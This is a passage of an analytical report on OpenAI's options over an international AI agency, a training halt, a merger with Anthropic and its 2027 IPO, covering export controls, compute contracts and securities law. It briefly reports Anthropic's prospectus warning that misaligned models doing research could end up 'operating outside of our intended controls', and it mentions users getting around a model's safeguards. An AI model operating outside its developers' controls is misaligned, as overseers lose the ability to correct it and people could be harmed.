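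In June, the government then used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). Within days of the order, cybersecurity executives had asked the government to lift it, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them (ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026)).

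By late June the White House was also pressing for limits on OpenAI's latest models, according to *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026). In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The explicit threat came in an interview that The Information published on 19 October, the same day it reported Altman's three paths. The interview was with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, and ran under the headline *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. "Vows" may be a little strong, since Michael was answering a question. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that the interviewers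 asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and Michael said they were. He also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department.

Michael's example was Anthropic, not OpenAI. He said Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model after the government learned that users could get around its safeguards, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. Stan also reports that Michael questioned the motives of AI companies that ask for regulation, so OpenAI cannot assume that calling for an agency would count as cooperation.

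Anthropic's experience shows the limits of this pressure. It lost the Pentagon as a partner and had two models offline for weeks, but still listed its shares successfully in November. A lab can survive without military contracts, but an order that kept all its models offline for longer would be much more dangerous.

### Who would let inspectors into the data centres?

OpenAI could show inspectors its training logs and unreleased models, but inspectors could enter buildings owned by Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle only if those companies agreed or a law compelled them to allow it. The companies would also need to protect other customers' data in the same buildings.

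Ownership can be more complicated when Microsoft leases the data centre. In its annual report, Microsoft disclosed $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun in June 2026. Inspectors who wanted to attach monitoring devices to chips in a leased building might need permission from OpenAI, Microsoft and perhaps the landlord.

Cloud companies could make an agency's work easier. A provider knows how many chips a customer has and how much power they draw, so inspectors could compare its records with OpenAI's logs. A lab would find it harder to hide a training run if its supplier had to lie too. But Microsoft and Amazon have invested in the labs they would be helping to inspect, and Microsoft is developing frontier models itself (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). The agency would also have to inspect Microsoft as a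 developer. Otherwise Microsoft might be able to keep improving models licensed from OpenAI after the agency had ordered OpenAI to stop.

The US government could also bar foreign inspectors from OpenAI's models within hours, using an order like the one in June that covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Inspectors at the planned campus in the United Arab Emirates would need that country's permission too, and the US government controls the export of the chips.

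OpenAI could deal with part of the problem now by writing inspection rights into new computing contracts, which would be better evidence that it supports an agency than publishing another essay. Suppliers would probably charge for the inconvenience, but OpenAI is a big enough customer to ask for these rights.

### What would a six-month halt cost?

Under a "take-or-pay" contract, a customer pays for capacity even if it doesn't use it. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $22 billion of computing from CoreWeave, a cloud company that told investors in its prospectus that most of its revenue came from such contracts. Microsoft has not published enough of its contract with OpenAI to show whether the Azure terms are also take-or-pay.

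Suppose that it is, and that an agency stops OpenAI's training for six months. At the July–September rate of $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $20 billion over that time. Assume that OpenAI's sales are also $10 billion a quarter. The 20% revenue share would then be $4 billion, leaving $16 billion for computing. That is close to the $250 billion commitment spread evenly over seven years, which comes to about $18 billion every six months. Assume also that half of the computing is for training and research and half is for inference, which means running finished models for customers.

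| Payment to Microsoft over six months | Amount | What would cover it during the halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | $4 billion | Customers' payments, since it is a percentage of sales |
| Computing for inference | $8 billion | Customers' payments |
| Computing for training and research | $8 billion | No matching income, unless OpenAI finds another use for the chips |
| Total | $20 billion | |

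In this example, OpenAI would take in $20 billion from customers. After paying the revenue share and the cost of inference, it would have $8 billion left, which would just cover the idle chips. It would have to pay salaries and its other suppliers from savings or new investment.

OpenAI would owe Microsoft the same $20 billion whether or not it halted training, but if it halted, it would get no new models for $8 billion of that. If it paid only for what it used, it could save the $8 billion, and stopping would be much easier to afford. Take-or-pay contracts therefore make a lab less willing to stop, even though they don't add to the cash cost of stopping.

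The idle chips would cost $4.8 billion if inference took 70% of the computing, and $11.2 billion if it took 30%. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, so it could probably use at least some of the idle chips to serve more customers.

The main danger to OpenAI's finances is that customers might leave for newer models. If sales fell by 10%, OpenAI would lose $2 billion in revenue and pay Microsoft $0.4 billion less, making it $1.6 billion worse off. A halt that applied to every lab would reduce this risk, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. That gives OpenAI a financial reason to prefer an agency to stopping alone.

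The legal basis for the halt could also affect how much OpenAI owes. Commercial contracts often excuse a company when a government order makes performance impossible, but many still require it to pay. OpenAI would have a weaker case if it stopped because of a voluntary promise to an agency, since a supplier could reasonably argue that OpenAI chose to stop. OpenAI would be safer with a national law or new contracts that suspended such payments.

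### Which contracts would a merger disturb?

A merger would need approval from OpenAI's Foundation and regulators, and partners might also have a right to object. Commercial contracts often bar a company from transferring them without the other party's consent, and some let a partner leave if control of the company changes. OpenAI's contract terms on this point are not public.

The structure of the deal could avoid some of these problems. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that a company had not transferred its contracts when a buyer acquired it and kept it as a subsidiary. If Anthropic bought OpenAI this way, many of OpenAI's contracts could continue unchanged, although a clause that specifically covered a change of control would still apply.

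Microsoft's licence is the hardest problem. It covers OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, and the announcement does not explain whether that includes technology OpenAI acquires. A similar question came up in 2025, when OpenAI tried to buy the coding start-up Windsurf for about $3 billion. The deal collapsed, and press reports partly blamed a dispute over whether Microsoft would get access to Windsurf's technology. Anthropic's shareholders would have far more to protect and would surely want the answer in writing before they voted.

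Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's research methods is less clear. Lockwood explains in notes on the October 2025 deal that Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential development methods until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. The deal treated model weights and architectures separately. The April announcement mentions only "models and products", so outsiders can't tell whether the right to methods survived. If it did, researchers from a merged lab might have to share their methods with a company building competing models.

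A joint institution might avoid the problem by owning its research and licensing the finished models back to its members. Microsoft's rights would then probably cover OpenAI's products but not the institution's methods. Microsoft could object that OpenAI had moved its research elsewhere to get around the licence. OpenAI could point out that the October 2025 terms already allowed it to develop some products with third parties.

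Suppliers that back both labs would have reasons to support and oppose a merger. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would all own shares in the merged company and would gain if it succeeded. But they now sell to two labs that compete for chips, and a merged lab could bargain for lower prices or cancel duplicate projects. It would still inherit both labs' purchase commitments, so it could not quickly save much by combining their research. SoftBank, which has no known stake in Anthropic, would mainly care how much of the merged company OpenAI's shareholders received.

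If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the Pentagon would also have fewer alternatives. In February it could threaten Anthropic partly because three other labs were available. The government would find it harder to do without the merged lab, and might respond by demanding more control. OpenAI could offer foreign governments access to win their approval, and it has reportedly discussed a similar plan before. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reports that before Amodei left, the company discussed a plan involving American, Chinese and Russian access to its future AGI.

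### What would the partners expect if OpenAI backed neither?

No contract would need to change, which is an advantage. But the contracts depend on OpenAI continuing to grow. The reported Oracle contract alone would cost about $60 billion a year if spread evenly, more than the $40 billion in total annual sales assumed in the six-month example. To pay for it, OpenAI would have to sell much more, raise more money or renegotiate.

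OpenAI's partners are also exposed. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% in June on news that OpenAI might delay its listing, Dina reports. Microsoft warned shareholders in its annual report that AI partners may change their plans and use less of its cloud than it expects. It has already built or leased much of the capacity, so if OpenAI slowed down, Microsoft might well prefer renegotiating to pushing its biggest AI customer into default. OpenAI may therefore have more freedom to slow down than the headline figures suggest, particularly if it asks for new terms before it runs short of money.

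But none of these partners has an obvious reason to ask OpenAI to slow down. Nvidia sells more chips when labs race, and Amazon reportedly tied part of its investment to milestones that a long pause could delay. When Altman said OpenAI cannot lose ground to competitors, he was probably thinking as much about keeping these companies' confidence as about safety.

Even if OpenAI did not commit to an international agency, the US government would still have leverage over it and could decide who may use its models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August technology companies were proposing safety measures to keep their federal contracts.

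If OpenAI did try to win outright, Microsoft would be an obstacle. The April agreement licenses OpenAI's models and products to Microsoft through 2032, and Microsoft has its own data centres and researchers. Even if OpenAI cut Anthropic off from new chips, it would still have a well-funded competitor with a licence to its best models. To shut out everyone, OpenAI would have to buy back that licence, wait for it to expire or break it.

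## What would each choice mean for the planned 2027 IPO?

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027, and Altman's year runs until mid-October. Unless the company decides early, investors will buy shares without knowing whether it will ask for outside limits on its training, try to merge with a rival or keep competing. The law allows this as long as OpenAI describes the uncertainty honestly. But if it made a costly commitment a few months later, some of those investors would probably sue.

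### How did the listing slip to 2027?

OpenAI confirmed on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). It set no date, and by the end of the month the press was reporting a delay to 2027. Dina writes that Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price. According to Ma, SpaceX had also just raised $85 billion in its own IPO, and its shares jumped and then quickly fell.

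OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff on 19 August (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026) that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner. She called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise" (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and Friar said this gave it flexibility on timing.

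Altman told Fortune on 11 September that, on the timing of the IPO, "I would say not 2026". *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes this as the first on-the-record confirmation of the delay. Altman said that, with everything happening on safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) wondered whether fears about the future were easier to discuss than present concerns. The doubt is fair, because reports that Altman was holding out for a higher price came out in June, before OpenAI disclosed the July hack, though safety may well have become a reason later.

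Brockman said in early November that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 1 December, the Financial Times reported a more precise date, the first half of 2027, citing six people familiar with OpenAI's fundraising. OpenAI has not announced that date. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) presents it as a delay, which is true only relative to the original 2026 plan. The date is more specific than what Friar told staff in August, and no later.

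### Could OpenAI wait until it has decided?

OpenAI needs money more than it did in August. In September, investors were offering to value it at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). It set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October, it had cut the amount to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). It now wants at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and investors still have doubts about the price (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*).

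OpenAI's funding round had raised about $11 billion by early November. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients were interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

Weak sales don't explain the reluctance. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, grew more than 70% in the third quarter. That fits the 20% growth Friar reported for June to July, which would compound to 73% over three months. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. In early December, however, a Fortune headline called the growth rate "reportedly stagnating", which may refer to the months since September.

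The losses are a better explanation. According to the same Financial Times report, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion from operations in the third quarter, including the cost of paying staff in shares. The Information reported that OpenAI could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. At the 2027 rate, $11 billion would last a little over three months.

Even a listing on 30 June would come three and a half months before Altman's deadline. Delaying it until mid-October would require about $12 billion in cash from other sources, slightly more than the current round has raised so far. OpenAI could probably cover that if the round closes and it still has enough of the $122 billion from March. But part of Amazon's investment reportedly depends on a listing or on achieving AGI, so waiting could also delay that money.

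### What must a prospectus reveal about an undecided strategy?

OpenAI does not have to choose a path before it lists, but its prospectus must include the material facts that SEC rules require and any others needed to avoid misleading investors. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The prospectus must also discuss the main risks of buying the shares and known uncertainties reasonably likely to materially affect the company's results.

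If OpenAI's prospectus described plans to train larger models through 2028 but left out that its executives expected to decide within months whether to seek outside limits on training, a court might well find it misleading. Buyers can recover losses from the company for a material omission even if it was an honest mistake. Directors and the banks selling the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly.

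Standard risk warnings might not protect OpenAI. In a 2021 case about a security flaw in the Google+ social network, a federal appeals court in California ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. OpenAI could write that it "may" support limits on its training, but not if it had already agreed to them.

Courts have a specific test for whether merger talks matter to investors. Basic Inc., which made materials for steel furnaces, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, then announced a merger. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that talks don't matter to investors until the companies agree on price and structure. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this and said the answer depends on both how likely the merger is and how large it would be.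 Board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations are evidence that a merger is likely.

If, for example, a merger with Anthropic had a 5% chance of happening and would change OpenAI's value by $250 billion, its expected effect would be $12.5 billion, or 1% of OpenAI's target valuation. Courts don't set a percentage at which a possible merger becomes material, but the example shows how even an unlikely one could be if it were large enough. Altman's talk alone is weak evidence that a merger is probable, because he described an idea the industry had discussed and no lab is known to be negotiating. A letter from OpenAI's bankers to Anthropic would be stronger evidence.

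A company can usually refuse to comment on merger rumours, but it can't deny ongoing talks. It has less freedom to stay silent in its prospectus than after the IPO. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the main rule against securities fraud, but noted that the law on prospectuses expressly covers omissions.

### What could Altman say in public before the listing?

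US law generally bars a company from offering shares to the public before it publicly files its prospectus, and the SEC can treat publicity that creates interest in the shares as an offer. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing in a few sentences, saying little more than that it had not set a price or the number of shares. After filing publicly, a company can promote the offering, but written offers generally have to be made in a prospectus.

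In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google had to add the whole text to its prospectus. Salesforce postponed its listing the same year after its chief executive was featured in a New York Times article. Altman gives many interviews, so the limits on publicity before an IPO could constrain him. He could probably still argue for international inspections in a speech or before Congress, provided he didn't suggest that they made OpenAI a good investment.

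A company can legally sound out large institutional investors in private, so OpenAI could ask them how much less they would pay for its shares if it committed to an international AI agency.

Under the SEC procedure described in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI must also publish its confidential drafts along with the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. The first draft dates from June 2026, four months before Altman's talk. Anyone will be able to compare that draft with later ones to see whether OpenAI changed how it describes pauses, mergers or outside control.

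### What did Anthropic tell investors?

Anthropic (2026) made its prospectus public on 26 October, and its shares began trading 24 days later. The prospectus is about 300 pages long. Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company worried that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also warned that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned ones could end up "operating outside of our intended controls". It added that its ability to measure alignment may decline and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe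 (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

Anthropic also had to update these warnings as its research advanced. On 2 November it added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI could face the same problem in the spring if its automated research gets close to a limit it has set for itself.

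Anthropic was less open about what it would give up for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company would bring in independent evaluators but would pace its development only if the whole industry did. He reads Anthropic as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and expecting to lose to rivals without it. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

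Anthropic's investors also have little say over this. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, a test Anthropic has not yet faced as a public company.

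### Did the warnings hurt the shares?

Before the IPO, there were reasons to expect investors to value Anthropic lower. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some would pay less for a public benefit corporation. Investors also had little experience weighing catastrophic or existential risks against ordinary profits, a difficulty raised in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026).

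Faisal reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion rather than the $2 trillion first expected. The extreme warnings may have contributed to the lower valuation, but so may the autumn sell-off in AI shares and Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth. There was still plenty of demand, and the offering came to about $94 billion, including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy.

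After Anthropic's shares dipped early on below the offer price, its chief financial officer, Rao, sold 830,000 of them at about $90 to $92 on 27 November, according to *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026). Three days later, Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. By 4 December the shares were at about $120, roughly 30% above Rao's sale price.

Other news may explain the rise, and a week of trading proves little. But the announcement of a delay didn't cause a collapse. That is encouraging for a lab that wants to pause for a few weeks, though it doesn't show how investors would react to a year-long pause.

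### What would an agency cost shareholders?

A general endorsement of an agency would probably have little effect on the share price, because no government is about to create one. A binding promise to obey halt orders could matter much more. Investors value a company by adding up its expected future profits, discounting later ones because later money is worth less to them.

This illustration uses OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion and a discount rate of 12% a year. If a halt delayed all future profits by one year, the company's value would fall to $1.25 trillion ÷ 1.12, or about $1.12 trillion, a loss of about $134 billion. If investors saw only a one-in-five chance of such a delay, the expected loss would be about $27 billion, or 2%.

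The calculation leaves out the reduction in risk, which is the main purpose of a halt. If a halt halved the risk of a disaster that would make OpenAI's shares worthless, from 20% to 10%, the gain would slightly outweigh the cost of the delay. It also leaves out competitors. If OpenAI stopped alone and permanently lost a tenth of its later profits to them, its value would fall much further.

| Illustration, at a 12% discount rate | Value of OpenAI |
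|---|---|
| No delay | $1.25 trillion |
| One-year delay, nothing else changes | $1.12 trillion |
| One-year delay, and rivals take a tenth of later profits | $1.00 trillion |
| One-year delay, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80% to 90% | $1.26 trillion |

An agency that stopped every lab at once would avoid the third case. The example is still too favourable in one respect, because it assumes that OpenAI's costs would move back a year along with its income, but OpenAI would still have to pay many of its computing bills during a halt. Shareholders also may not count the full benefit of avoiding a disaster, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

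### Would a merger replace the IPO?

If OpenAI were seriously negotiating a merger with Anthropic next spring, it would probably have to postpone the IPO. Investors couldn't sensibly price shares that might soon become a stake in a different company, and the talks could collapse if OpenAI disclosed them. If Anthropic bought OpenAI with its own shares, OpenAI wouldn't need an IPO, because its owners would receive shares that already trade. But they would have to wait for regulators to approve the deal, and OpenAI would need another source of cash in the meantime.

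A merger announced just after the IPO would cause more trouble. If OpenAI listed in June and announced a deal in October, shareholders who lost money would want to know what its directors and bankers had been discussing in June. Their lawyers would certainly cite the one-year deadline, although it would not prove that a merger was likely.

The prospectus might also have to address the Charter's promise to stop competing, because a reasonable investor would surely consider it important that the company might voluntarily help a competitor. OpenAI could explain when the promise applies or say that it no longer does, but omitting the promise would be risky while the Charter remains on its website.

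### What would investors be buying if OpenAI backed neither?

Choosing neither would be the easiest to explain. Like Anthropic, OpenAI could describe severe risks, promise some safety measures of its own and continue to compete. It could also keep its forecast that revenue will triple in 2027. A long halt would make that forecast very hard to meet, so the forecast already gives investors a reason to expect OpenAI to keep going.

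Investors might pay more for OpenAI without binding limits, but they would also carry more of the risk that a serious accident leads to an emergency order to stop. No agreed rules would set how long such an order might last or whether it would cover rivals.

If OpenAI hadn't decided by the IPO, it would have to avoid making "neither" look permanent. A fair prospectus would explain that OpenAI might later agree to outside limits that reduce its profits, and that its competitors might not agree to them. Many investors would probably accept that risk, as Anthropic's did despite much more alarming warnings. They would be less forgiving if OpenAI said a decision was distant and then announced one a few months later.

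### How far may directors put the mission first?

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh shareholders' returns, the company's public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. They can therefore choose a less profitable course. The law protects them if they are well informed, have no personal interest in the decision and choose something that a person of sound judgement could approve.

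OpenAI's directors have even more freedom on safety and security, where they may consider only the mission. Ma reports that Altman told Fortune this was why OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure, since the mission might call for choices that would not clearly benefit the business or its investors. If the Foundation keeps its right to appoint the directors, public shareholders won't be able to vote them out for supporting an agency.

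But listing would make it much easier to sue the directors. Shareholders of a private public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance these interests only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth $25 billion. Once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. Such a suit would be hard to win against careful directors, and a shareholder could also sue to argue that they were neglecting the mission.

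A lawsuit over disclosure would be more likely. Shareholders could accept that OpenAI was entitled to pause and still claim that the prospectus had hidden how willing it was to do so. The directors' freedom to put safety first would not be a defence against that claim.

### Is it easier to commit before the listing or after it?

After the listing, OpenAI would have more cash to pay for a halt. If it sold 5% of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation, it would raise $62.5 billion, enough to cover about a year and a half of cash burn at its projected 2027 rate. Going public would also make a commitment more believable to governments and rival labs, because OpenAI would have to report regularly and investors could sue if it misled them about whether it was keeping the commitment.

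An IPO would also increase the pressure against accepting a halt. Much of OpenAI's staff would see the value of their shares change every day, and the company might need a strong share price to raise more money. If the price fell after OpenAI accepted a halt, lawsuits would quickly follow.

OpenAI could get most of the benefits of both by putting the commitment in the prospectus. Buyers would know about it before they paid, so they would have little basis to claim later that OpenAI had misled them. In the illustration, even a guaranteed one-year delay would reduce the proceeds from selling 5% by only about $7 billion, from $62.5 billion to $55.8 billion. The existing owners would bear most of the loss in value, and they might object strongly.

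To list on 30 June, OpenAI would have to choose by about May, well before Altman's year ends. If it took as long as Anthropic to go from public filing to trading, it would have to publish its prospectus by about 6 June, and its lawyers and the SEC would need time before that. If it can't decide by May, it would do better to list after October, provided it can raise the money to wait.
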